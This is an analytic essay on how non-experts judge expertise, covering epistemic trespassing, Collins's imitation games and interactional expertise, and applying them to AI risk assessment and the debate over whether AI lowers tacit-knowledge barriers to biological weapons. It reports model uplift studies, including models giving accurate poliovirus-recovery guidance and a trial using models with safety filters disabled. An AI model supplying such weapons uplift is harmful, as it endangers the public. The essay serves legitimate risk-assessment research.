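Levy accepts that people use all five kinds of evidence and that doing so weeds out some bad sources. But Goldman also wanted a way to show that one novice is trusting well and another badly, and Levy argues that the evidence doesn't provide this. According to Levy, people who accept climate science and people who reject it both look at credentials, funding and agreement, but they started out trusting different universities, journals and news channels. People use this evidence to extend trust from old sources to new ones,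 so it helps only those who already trust the right sources. Using it to settle a real dispute would take expertise that novices lack. Levy would rather change people's surroundings, for instance by giving reliable news sources a wider reach, much as trade associations came to vouch for sellers whom buyers no longer knew personally.

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* reaches a more moderate conclusion by distinguishing between fields. In an obvious field, outsiders can see the results. Aeroplanes rarely crash, so it makes sense to trust aeronautical engineers and the licences they give one another. Particle physics is a subtle field, because outsiders cannot tell good work from bad. But nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anybody can see that reactors work. A subtle field with no such connection to an obvious one is a cognitive island, where only experts can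 recognise experts. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality and aesthetics.

Expert advice is still somewhat useful on an island, since people with moderately good judgment can use it to find somebody better. People with poor judgment tend to choose poor advisers, who then make their judgment worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

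Every field in an AI risk assessment has some connection to things outsiders can observe. In virology and chip engineering, for example, outsiders can see that vaccines and chips work. But these successes may not be relevant to the claim in question. A working vaccine is little evidence about how far an untrained person would get with a chatbot, and a chip can run perfectly for years without anyone trying to tamper with it. Estimates of how many people would attempt an unprecedented attack have the least connection to anything outsiders can observe.

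Writers disagree about how well outsiders can judge experts. Watson, in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to decide between experts who disagree. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges and jurors can often use credentials and track records to recognise a witness who has strayed outside their field.

Levy's argument is strong for old public controversies, where organised campaigns have had decades to imitate every sign of expertise. He says that if track records could settle such a dispute, they would usually have done so by now. That reasoning applies less to a recent claim that nobody has yet traced to its source. A professional assessor also has more time than a television viewer and can commission a test. A sign of expertise can be useful even if it doesn't settle the dispute. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 helps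 a little, provided the assessor has some reason to think the ratio isn't really 1.

### Epistemic trespassing

Finding a genuine expert is not enough, because the expert may be speaking outside their field. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) describes trespassers as experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack expertise. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against atomic weapons, and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical studies found no such effect, Pauling accused the researchers of fraud. Vitamin manufacturers helped pay for his campaign to promote vitamin C.

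Trespassing is hardest to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from more than one field. The cause of the extinction that killed the dinosaurs is one, since it involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI makes a deliberate epidemic likelier is clearly another. Ballantyne argues that anyone who answers such a question, and knows that they lack some of the relevant evidence or skills, has a reason to be less confident. They might have a good defence:

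- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. Astronomers can say this about astrology, but outsiders often dismiss a field because they misunderstand it.
- Their own evidence settles the question. In that case it is odd that the other experts are still arguing.
- Their skills carry over.

Ballantyne expects the last defence to be among the most common, and discusses an experiment on how skills transfer. Boys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target, some after hearing an explanation of how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had heard the explanation needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. So knowledge transfers, at least between two versions of the same task. Moving from virology to terrorism is a much bigger step, and Ballantyne cites research suggesting that people who fail to transfer a skill often believe they have succeeded.

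DiPaolo (2022) instead locates the wrong in the abuse of an expert's authority. Novices are vulnerable because they have to rely on experts, and a trespasser neglects this vulnerability. That explains why Pauling did more harm than an unknown enthusiast with the same opinions would have.

Some philosophers are more relaxed about crossing disciplinary boundaries. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, thinks much of it is neighbourly and legitimate, and *Friend or Foe?* points to discoveries that depended on trespassers. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that people have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that a justified trespasser must also know whom to defer to, and how far. An assessor who has read widely about viruses may still not know which virologists their peers take seriously.

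Ballantyne offers an assessor three ways to avoid trespassing. The first is to become an expert in the second field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when neuroscientists began to make claims about free will. This is practical for one extra field but not for five. The second is to answer only the part of the question that falls within one's own field, but then the government doesn't get an answer to its question. The third is to make a conditional claim, which avoids trespassing because it asserts only that the multiplication is right. Righetti could say that if a release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and the other five values are also right, then the expected deaths are about 2,000 a year.

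But someone has to decide whether the "if" is true. In Levy's stricter sense, a trespasser is a person who settles a question in another field by weighing the evidence themselves rather than accepting testimony. Righetti did this, perhaps sensibly, by preferring past cases to the terrorism experts' answers.

A panel of experts from several fields may be able to answer a hybridized question without trespassing, as *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* suggests in reply to Ballantyne. This only works if the members keep to their own subjects, which Righetti's reviewers did not. An AI risk assessor probably can't avoid trespassing altogether, but can avoid the abuse that DiPaolo describes by naming the source of each borrowed number and stating which numbers are personal judgments. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* holds that a witness in court who merely says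 "I am not speaking as an expert here" has not done enough. A disclaimer at the front of a report is presumably not enough either when the headline figure will be widely quoted.

### When the outsider is an AI researcher

People who want to know how dangerous AI is often ask "AI experts" without distinguishing between specialties within machine learning. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. A basic idea in AI safety research is "instrumental convergence", which means that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than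 their supervisors.

The abstract of Field's paper says that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but according to the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. A reader who copies the figure from the abstract will repeat the mistake, and a dozen such copies would not be evidence that the abstract is correct.

Someone who doesn't know the term may still have considered the idea and agree with it. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Specialisation makes such gaps normal, and 43% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a standard concept in machine learning theory.

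Field found that people who knew the safety terms were more worried, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. When Field had respondents read a short passage, usually one that warned about the dangers of technology, their opinions hardly changed. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, perhaps those with the strongest views, and most of the few safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The 63% figure is therefore rough, but only a very large error would make it safe to assume that a machine-learning researcher knows the AI safety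 literature.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, found that researchers disagree about what counts as good evidence. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 32 of them technical, and interviewed 17. Respondents rated how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, from the erosion of skills to human extinction. Some methods involved human subjects, as the trial by Hong and colleagues did, and others, such as automated benchmarks, did not. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated the methods with human subjects 0.74 points higher than the others. Among technical researchers this preference was 0.32 points smaller, a difference that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. Technical researchers also collaborated least with other disciplines.

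Some doubts about studies of people are reasonable. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that existing trials of how people use AI were badly designed and poorly controlled. Other doubts seem to come from unfamiliarity, as when a technical researcher supposed that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Technical researchers may also neglect human studies partly because they cannot afford them. One interviewee had planned an experiment that would have cost $300,000, while another said a computational paper cost under $1,000.

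Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings these disciplines together, so their sample probably leaves out the technical researchers least interested in other fields, and the true divide could be wider. Goldman's question about interests applies here too, because some of the authors specialise in research with people and have a professional reason to think that others undervalue it. But they asked both sides, and several technical researchers were just as critical of their own field's benchmarks, including one who called a typical score "literally a number we decided".

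## Interactional expertise: speaking a discipline without practising it

Experts from different disciplines could check one another's claims more easily if someone on the team understood more than one discipline. Few people have time to become both a working virologist and a working machine-learning researcher. They may not need to if the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans are right that people can come to understand a discipline by talking with its members for long enough.

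### Learning the talk

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a discipline. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about the discipline as its members do, and a person can have it without being able to do the work. The main example Collins (2016) gives in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* is his own career studying the physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. He couldn't do their calculations, build their equipment or help write their papers, but by the late 1990s he was having fluent technical conversations with them. Practitioners normally have both kinds of expertise, so Collins and Evans call someone with only interactional expertise a "special" interactional expert.

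Learning to talk like this takes years. Collins first interviewed the physicists in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists, and went to nearly every conference and workshop they held. Much of the learning happened over coffee and dinner.

Reading the journals is no substitute for talking with specialists, because a journal doesn't show which of its papers the field takes seriously. In 1996 Joe Weber, who had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists what they made of it and found that he was the only person who had read it. They had stopped believing Weber, so they ignored the paper, but it looked respectable enough that a diligent outsider could have wasted weeks on it. Almost twenty years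 later it still passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server.

Interactional expertise rests on the idea that an individual can separate language from practice, even though a community cannot. Nobody could talk about tennis if nobody played it, but Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, think that someone who has never played could learn from tennis players what playing involves, without acquiring the skill. In its strongest form, the claim is that the best interactional experts would be indistinguishable from practitioners in any test that uses only language. Collins and Evans call this a bold conjecture and say they did not really believe it when they began testing it on blind people.

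Collins and Evans also resist attempts to loosen the definition. Their first version, from 2002, required only enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with specialists, and some philosophers would like to return to it. Collins and Evans reply that it would admit too many people. Parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism had read a great deal and cared intensely, but they had not spent time among vaccine researchers and couldn't tell which papers those researchers had dismissed. The same could easily be true of someone who has read widely about engineered viruses.

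### The imitation game

Researchers test for interactional expertise with the imitation game, a parlour game that Alan Turing adapted into his test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to some group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who also belongs to it and one who pretends to, and has to say which is which.

Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, began with colour-blindness and perfect pitch. Colour-blind people grow up among people who talk about colour, so they should be able to pass as colour perceivers. Most people have rarely discussed music with somebody who has perfect pitch (the ability to name a note on hearing it), so they should be bad at pretending to have it. The results fitted both predictions. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers as finding colour-blind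 people "indistinguishable from color perceivers". In a later experiment, blind people passed as sighted far more often than sighted people passed as blind (86% versus 13%).

These experiments had few participants. A test that small can reveal a gap as wide as 86% to 13%, but it would miss a modest difference, so it is poor evidence that two groups are the same.

The best-known game, which *Nature* reported in 2006, tested Collins himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and a second physicist in the field answered by email. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both answers to each question, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The organisers had banned mathematical and personal questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

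The two votes for Collins are weak evidence, since two judges tossing coins would both choose him a quarter of the time. The seven undecided judges are better evidence. If half of all gravitational-wave physicists could have spotted Collins from those answers, the chance that nine judges would all miss him is about 1 in 500. If a quarter could have, it is about 1 in 13. So most of the field probably couldn't have identified him, but a sizeable minority might have. All nine judges also read the same answers, so careless answers from the physicist would have made Collins look better to all of them. Back of Mind's *faking versus making* exaggerates the result, saying that all but one of the judges mistook the sociologist for the physicist.

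About ten years later, when he had been seeing much less of the physicists, Collins took a harder test, described in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017). A physicist set eight new questions, again without calculations, for nine people. One was whether ten times more laser power would make a detector more sensitive. Markers saw the 72 answers in random order and scored each from one ("does not know GW physics") to four ("knows GW physics"), so the maximum total per person was 32. The table shows the average totals.

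| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | By two social scientists who knew Collins's work | By two other social scientists | By two physicists from another university | By Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 11 |
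| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 18 | 28 |

The gravitational-wave physicists marked Collins close to their colleagues and well above scientists who worked down the corridor from them. The social scientists with no background in the subject gave everybody roughly the same mark, which supports Levy's doubts about novices as judges, though only two of them did the marking. The groups were so small that the two-point gap between Collins and the physicists could easily be luck, but the gap of six or more points between him and everybody else is harder to explain by luck.

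Collins thought his score was higher than he deserved. He had marked the physicists down on a question about why a detector might be built underground, because he was sure they had the reason wrong. His own answer, about changes in air density, had been correct ten years earlier, but he had missed physicists' later finding that tiny ripples in the ground mattered much more. Most such gaps would take only a short conversation to fill. His knowledge of the people was harder to restore. In the two days after the first detection of gravitational waves in 2015, Collins saved emails from 45 people and roughly knew 20 of them. A few years before, he would have known about 40 and had a better idea of whose opinion to take seriously.

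*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment with mixed results. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges decided, one description at a time, whether each was genuine. Blind judges were the best at detecting sighted people who pretended to be blind. Their score corresponds to about 68% correct for a judge with no bias towards either answer, compared with 59% for sighted students who seldom met blind people. However, sighted students also detected blind people who pretended to be sighted, at about 63%, although the theory predicted they would do no better than chance.

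The most relevant judges for AI risk were 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, with an average of 13 years' experience. They scored about 63% on the descriptions of blindness, which was not statistically different from the students' score. Long professional contact may therefore teach people less than they suppose, although the test was narrow. The judges could also have used length as a clue without understanding blindness, since genuine descriptions by blind people averaged 338 words and the imitations 184. Arsal and colleagues also point out that some people in the earlier blindness experiment took several roles, while the analysis treated their results as independent. This makes the figures of 86% and 13% less certain.

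### Whether talk is enough for judgment

Collins argues that scientific institutions already rely on interactional expertise. Peer reviewers have rarely used the exact technique they are reviewing, and the manager of a large project chooses between technologies that other people will build. Collins watched committees make technical decisions, including at high-level meetings of the US National Science Foundation. Members discussed the results of experiments and calculations but did none in the meetings. Even within a field, each specialist practises only one or two of its many crafts and understands the rest through conversation, so an outsider who practises none is not much worse off.

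In *Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's book in Physics World, a physicist objects that the test left out mathematics, which is central to physicists' work. Collins and Evans had claimed that many physicists don't need it, but an experimental gravitational-wave physicist the reviewer asked disagreed. The reviewer would also rather have a paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could pass the test, because the physicist has handled data and equipment.

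Collins's second test counts somewhat against the reviewer. Physicists from other specialities did little better than social scientists at answering, and the two from another university were poor at recognising good answers (one gave almost the same mark to everybody). But they answered and marked without calculations, whereas a referee has time to look things up and can check the algebra. The sociologist is probably better at judging whether a paper addresses a question that matters to the field, and the physicist at finding an error in it. An AI evaluation needs both kinds of judgment. Practitioners discuss where beginners fail, so a good listener could learn to judge whether a set of laboratory questions covers those points. But whether a written procedure would work may depend on details that practitioners handle without thinking and so never mention.

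Interactional experts can also pick up one side's opinions along with the language. In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, which was building gravitational-wave detectors with four-kilometre arms. Barish said that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced noise to the required level, and that the extra length would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had recycled its laser light, as the large detectors would have to. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that recycling could create noise the prototype had never shown, but he considered this an engineering problem and not a fundamental one.

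It was a good question, and most readers of popular science could not have asked it. But Collins had based his case on the views of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, so if Barish had heard the objection from both men, he would have heard Spero's argument twice. An upgraded LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, so no unknown source of noise turned out to be fatal. Collins himself concluded that interactional expertise is almost never a sufficient basis for a decision like Barish's, partly because Barish, unlike Collins, had to take responsibility for the outcome. He suggested that it might count for more where public safety is at stake, since specialists tend to play down doubts they have grown used to.

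The imitation game also doesn't test whether somebody can predict accurately. The specialists who overestimated how well novices would do with AI in the trial by Hong and colleagues could presumably all talk convincingly about laboratory work. A bridging person who had learned to talk exactly like them would probably have made the same forecast.

### Who could bridge an AI evaluation

Collins and Evans suggest asking how long a person has spent in conversation with the relevant specialists, and the answer will differ for each field. A machine-learning researcher who has helped run a laboratory trial for a year, and eaten lunch with the biologists, may have begun to speak laboratory biology. One who commissioned a set of virology questions and attended a few meetings about them probably hasn't begun to speak virology. A former network defender who now works every day inside an AI company may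 speak machine learning quite well while still practising security. Interviews for a single study, such as Righetti's with virologists, are useful but fall far short of immersion.

Some conversations are closed to outsiders. Intelligence analysts who study terrorist plots often discuss their work only with people who have security clearance, and chip designers work under confidentiality agreements. A team may find many people who can discuss published research on chips or terrorism, but nobody who knows which of that research insiders ignore.

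Workshops bring specialists and developers together only briefly. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed specialists in university teaching who helped write criteria for judging a language model's output. One wanted to change the criteria live and watch the scores move, to see where the system was "not interpreting the information the way an expert would". Developers who sat through many such sessions might learn how teachers think. But the specialists wanted more guidance and more time for reflection, and some worried about how the project would use what they said.

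A company or government could test people before giving them a bridging role, such as an evaluator who links a machine-learning team and its virologists. Collins notes that recognising a right answer is nearly as good a sign of understanding as giving one, so the test could be easy to score.

1. A virologist from outside the project writes 20 questions about everyday laboratory judgment, avoiding anything that would help an attacker.
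2. Other virologists answer them, and so do well-read people who have never worked in a laboratory.
3. An editor makes the answers similar in length and style, so that the candidate cannot simply choose the longer one.
4. For each question, the candidate sees one answer from each group and picks the virologist's.

A candidate who knows nothing has a 50% chance of getting each pair right. The number of pairs and the pass mark determine how often a guesser passes and how often a good candidate fails.

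| Pairs | Pass mark | A guesser passes | Somebody who is right 60% of the time passes | Somebody who is right 80% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 11% | 50% |
| 12 | 10 | 1.9% | 8% | 56% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 13% | 80% |
| 40 | 27 | 1.9% | 21% | 98% |

With eight pairs, most guessers fail, but so do half of the candidates who would be right 80% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to six would let 14% of guessers pass. Twenty pairs are a reasonable compromise for a single appointment. But if five people who know nothing take the 20-pair test, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%, so a manager who tests many candidates or allows retakes should raise the pass mark.

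The candidate should also answer some questions, and virologists should mark the answers blind, mixed with answers from other virologists and from outsiders. If the markers cannot tell the outsiders from the virologists, the questions were too easy, and a good mark is no evidence of the candidate's expertise. The 2006 game did not include this check.

Neither exercise would show whether the candidate has absorbed one camp's opinions. To test for that, the organisers could choose a question on which virologists disagree, such as how far a trained biologist would get with an unfamiliar virus. The candidate would write the best case for each answer, and supporters of each would try to tell the candidate's version from one by a colleague. The organisers could also give the candidate real papers and ask which ones the field ignores. Collins and Evans regard the ability to answer this as a minimum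 requirement for interactional expertise, and a candidate could hardly acquire it by reading.

Collins and Evans expect most candidates to get some questions wrong, and recommend asking which ones and whether they matter for the job. An evaluator who understands cell culture but not animal experiments can still help to design a test of cell culture. Because the knowledge fades, the employer should retest evaluators every year or two with new questions.

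### Whether language models have it

Language models can talk fluently about every discipline in an AI risk assessment, but this may not make them interactional experts. In 2016 Collins called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream". In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that language models come much closer to human socialisation than earlier programs did, but maintains that their training is not equivalent to it. A child or a young scientist learns inside a small group that restricts what they hear and corrects them, whereas a model learns from the internet at large and its developers correct it afterwards.

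Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply this to science. Collins had sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper attacking their method, and asked why they wouldn't follow it up. The physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, and thought the paper was written in the style of a familiar kind of crank. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mostly through conversation in closed groups, which language models don't have access to. Models should therefore do well on settled science and badly at the research frontier, where little has been written down yet. Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a model among the physicists to listen, as Collins did. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, and add that Collins lacked one too.

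Collins and Thorne say that models have reached PhD level in searching the literature but not in original thought. The claim about original thought is out of date, because AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs are also awkward for the theory of expertise, which holds that people must learn to talk like the members of a field before they can contribute to it. Back of Mind guesses that mathematics is a special case, because a proof follows from what is already written down. Virology depends less on the written record, and a model that answers troubleshooting questions better than most virologists may still be unable to identify which published methods they have quietly stopped trusting.

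Other researchers think that models can acquire tacit knowledge, which experts cannot fully explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can infer this knowledge from experts' decisions and write it down in a form that helps novices. If this works widely, a model could learn from records of what experts did, without needing to overhear their conversation. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) also argues that models can have tacit knowledge, but defines it as implicit rules that cause a system's behaviour. Collins means something that people acquire from a social group, so his view and the paper's could both be right.

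Much of the disagreement depends on whether interactional expertise is defined by how people learned or by how well they perform. Collins and Evans define it by contact with the expert community and deny that passing an imitation game is a criterion. By their definition, a model that has only read cannot have it, however well it talks. A definition based on performance is more useful to a risk assessor, who could test a model in the same way as a human candidate. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) doesn't settle this, because its judges were trying to recognise a human, not an expert. In Google Research's *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, physicists did grade answers from six AI systems, but the systems date from late 2024 and the physicists did not compare the answers with a colleague's.

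A direct test would add a current model to the people answering the virologists' questions, and would include questions about recent work that the field discusses but hasn't published. If the model passed on the published work and failed on the rest, it could help a team understand the literature but not judge which parts of it virologists still believe. Candidates for a bridging role could also use a model that can pass to cheat on the test. Collins answered his questions by email, but candidates should now answer in a room without a computer.

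## Tacit knowledge and the dispute over AI and biological weapons

Making a virus takes both information and skill. AI models plainly help with the information, but how much that matters depends on what has been stopping people so far, and few AI researchers are in a position to know. They have to rely on biologists and historians, who disagree about whether hands-on skill is a strong or a weak barrier to biological weapons.

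In Righetti's model, the strength of the tacit knowledge barrier mostly affects L, the share of people who could make a known virus. Someone who thinks the barrier is strong would expect L to stay near Righetti's baseline, however good chatbots become at answering questions.

The skill in dispute is tacit knowledge, an idea that *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces to the economist Friedrich von Hayek and to Michael Polanyi. Hayek used it in 1945 to explain how buyers and sellers act on local understanding that they cannot write down. Polanyi argued in 1966 that scientists depend on traditions and learned practices as well as on explicit methods.

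### The case for a strong barrier

Since the 1980s, people have warned that one new technology after another would let untrained groups make biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks the warnings about AI repeat an old mistake. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026), she argues that analysts treat access to instructions as if it were the ability to follow them.

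Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce the weapon until some of its designers joined them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, local conditions and available expertise then took three more years of experiments. The whole effort took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. The Soviet smallpox weapon also required on-site help from its designers.

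Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that analysts who expect AI to overcome this barrier define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a collection of laboratory tips that nobody has yet written down. She describes several places where it resides:

- Individuals have personal skills, some of them unconscious. Another person can pick these up only by working beside them for a long time, and neither may notice it happening.
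- Teams have communal knowledge that no single member fully possesses, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up.
- Organisations have habits of reasoning and ways of dividing up work, which can help people learn from one another or prevent it.

A secret programme usually starts with little of this, and the precautions it takes against discovery make learning harder.

She also objects that most assessments stop at the first stage, designing or making the agent. Turning the agent into a weapon takes further stages, each of which requires different skills and may ruin the material. Even the US and Soviet programmes sometimes lost agents partway through.

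Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* makes a similar argument for readers interested in AI, using the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had perhaps $1 billion and a staff that included doctors and microbiologists. It made mistakes at several stages, and when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, it harmed nobody.

The staff at Stepnogorsk were professionals with samples and full instructions, so the delay is good evidence that documents alone are not enough. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, which, unlike documents, can answer questions. That objection applies less to the three years of adaptation, which the staff needed even with the designers' help. But the plant was producing a military weapon, while Righetti's lone wolf would rely on a virus that spreads by itself, so some of the later stages may matter less in that threat model.

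### The case for a weak barrier

Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research institute RAND. They think AI safety assessments have overestimated how much protection the need for tacit knowledge provides.

1. Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training, made the explosives for a bomb in 2011 using information he found online.
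2. His work was more complex than the laboratory work involved in handling animal viruses.
3. A determined person could therefore do the second kind of work without an apprenticeship.
4. Success in such projects consists of elements that words can describe, such as acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures.
5. Language models can supply the words. Three models from 2024 gave Brent and McKelvey accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

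*Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, adds that existing benchmarks overlook how much AI could help people who already have some skill.

Breivik's case shows that an untrained person can succeed, but nobody knows how many others tried something similar and gave up. The stories of Aum Shinrikyo and Stepnogorsk have the same weakness, since both sides argue from a few memorable cases. The comparison between explosives and viruses is also doubtful. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination usually makes little difference in chemistry, while a single stray bacterium can multiply and overwhelm a culture within hours.

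The fourth step depends partly on how tacit knowledge is defined. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, the RAND paper treats knowledge as tacit only until somebody puts it into words. By that definition, anything a model explains is no longer tacit, but a novice who has read the explanation may still be unable to do the work.

Working biologists have made a more detailed case. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and several colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue against putting every laboratory skill in one category. By their estimate, a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to run a protocol in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a protocol to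 local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

These estimates fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence better than the essay's title suggests. Three years of adaptation at Stepnogorsk fits "months to years". Even Olvera's remark that students may need more than 50 attempts to use a pipette properly is compatible with learning the skill in a few days. The two camps mostly agree about which skills are hard but disagree about whether an attacker would need them. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to causing harm requires only the basic skills.

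That claim is hard for an outsider to check, because a full defence of it would have to describe the route, which no responsible biologist would publish. Credentials don't settle it either. Jia and colleagues know how long students take to learn bench work, but that doesn't make them experts on how weapons programmes fail. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has that expertise, but her doctorate is in economics.

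### Who could test which premise

An AI researcher can run models, recruit volunteers and count correct answers. Several of the premises in this dispute need something more.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Who could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Models give correct advice on laboratory problems | Brent and McKelvey | An AI researcher, if biologists write the questions and the marking scheme |
| Novices cannot tell good advice from bad | Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | An AI researcher, if biologists first label the advice |
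| Good advice is enough to get a novice through the bench work | Brent and McKelvey | Practitioners with a laboratory, watching novices try |
| Making explosives is harder than handling animal viruses | Brent and McKelvey | Chemists and virologists together, or somebody who has done both |
| Teams hold knowledge that no member has | Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Historians and sociologists who can interview the members |
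| A small group would probably fail at the later stages | Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Veterans of weapons programmes, from experience only |

An AI researcher could repeat Brent and McKelvey's conversations about poliovirus with newer models in an afternoon, but would need a virologist to judge whether the answers were accurate. Accurate answers would not show that a beginner could act on them, and a conversation has no comparison group to show how the same person would have done with a search engine.

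Nobody can ethically test the last premise in the table. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that governments and companies keep key evidence about attackers and their technical difficulties confidential, and that the danger of these weapons often rules out testing. Researchers can therefore test only the earlier stages, using harmless substitutes.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

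The first studies of uplift found little effect. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild improvement from GPT-4, too small to distinguish from chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reasonably concluded that access to the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond that already posed by the internet. But the OpenAI and RAND studies assessed written answers or plans, and the models they used are long out of date.

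Then models began to beat specialists. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped develop, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment went wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the full set has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image.

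In the original study, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the best model in that study answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists answering questions in their own areas averaged 22.1%.

The result undermines one simple version of the strong-barrier view, that machines cannot learn practical troubleshooting from text. Virologists chose these questions because they reflect laboratory experience, and the model answered correctly twice as often as the virologists did.

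It is much less clear what the scores imply about making a virus. The virologists got nearly four-fifths of the questions wrong, yet people like them grow viruses as part of their jobs. They must have other ways of getting past a problem, such as repeating the experiment or asking a colleague. If a project contained three problems this hard, a model that is right 43.8% of the time would solve all three only about 8% of the time, assuming it had one chance at each and the results were independent. A skilled user could do better by noticing a bad answer and asking again.

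The *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues measured what novices could actually do. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes it as the largest and longest in-person trial of its kind. Hong and colleagues say that earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short.

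The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to the two groups. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

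Both groups could search the internet and watch videos. The AI group could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment.

Three of the five tasks formed the core: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring an amount of RNA.

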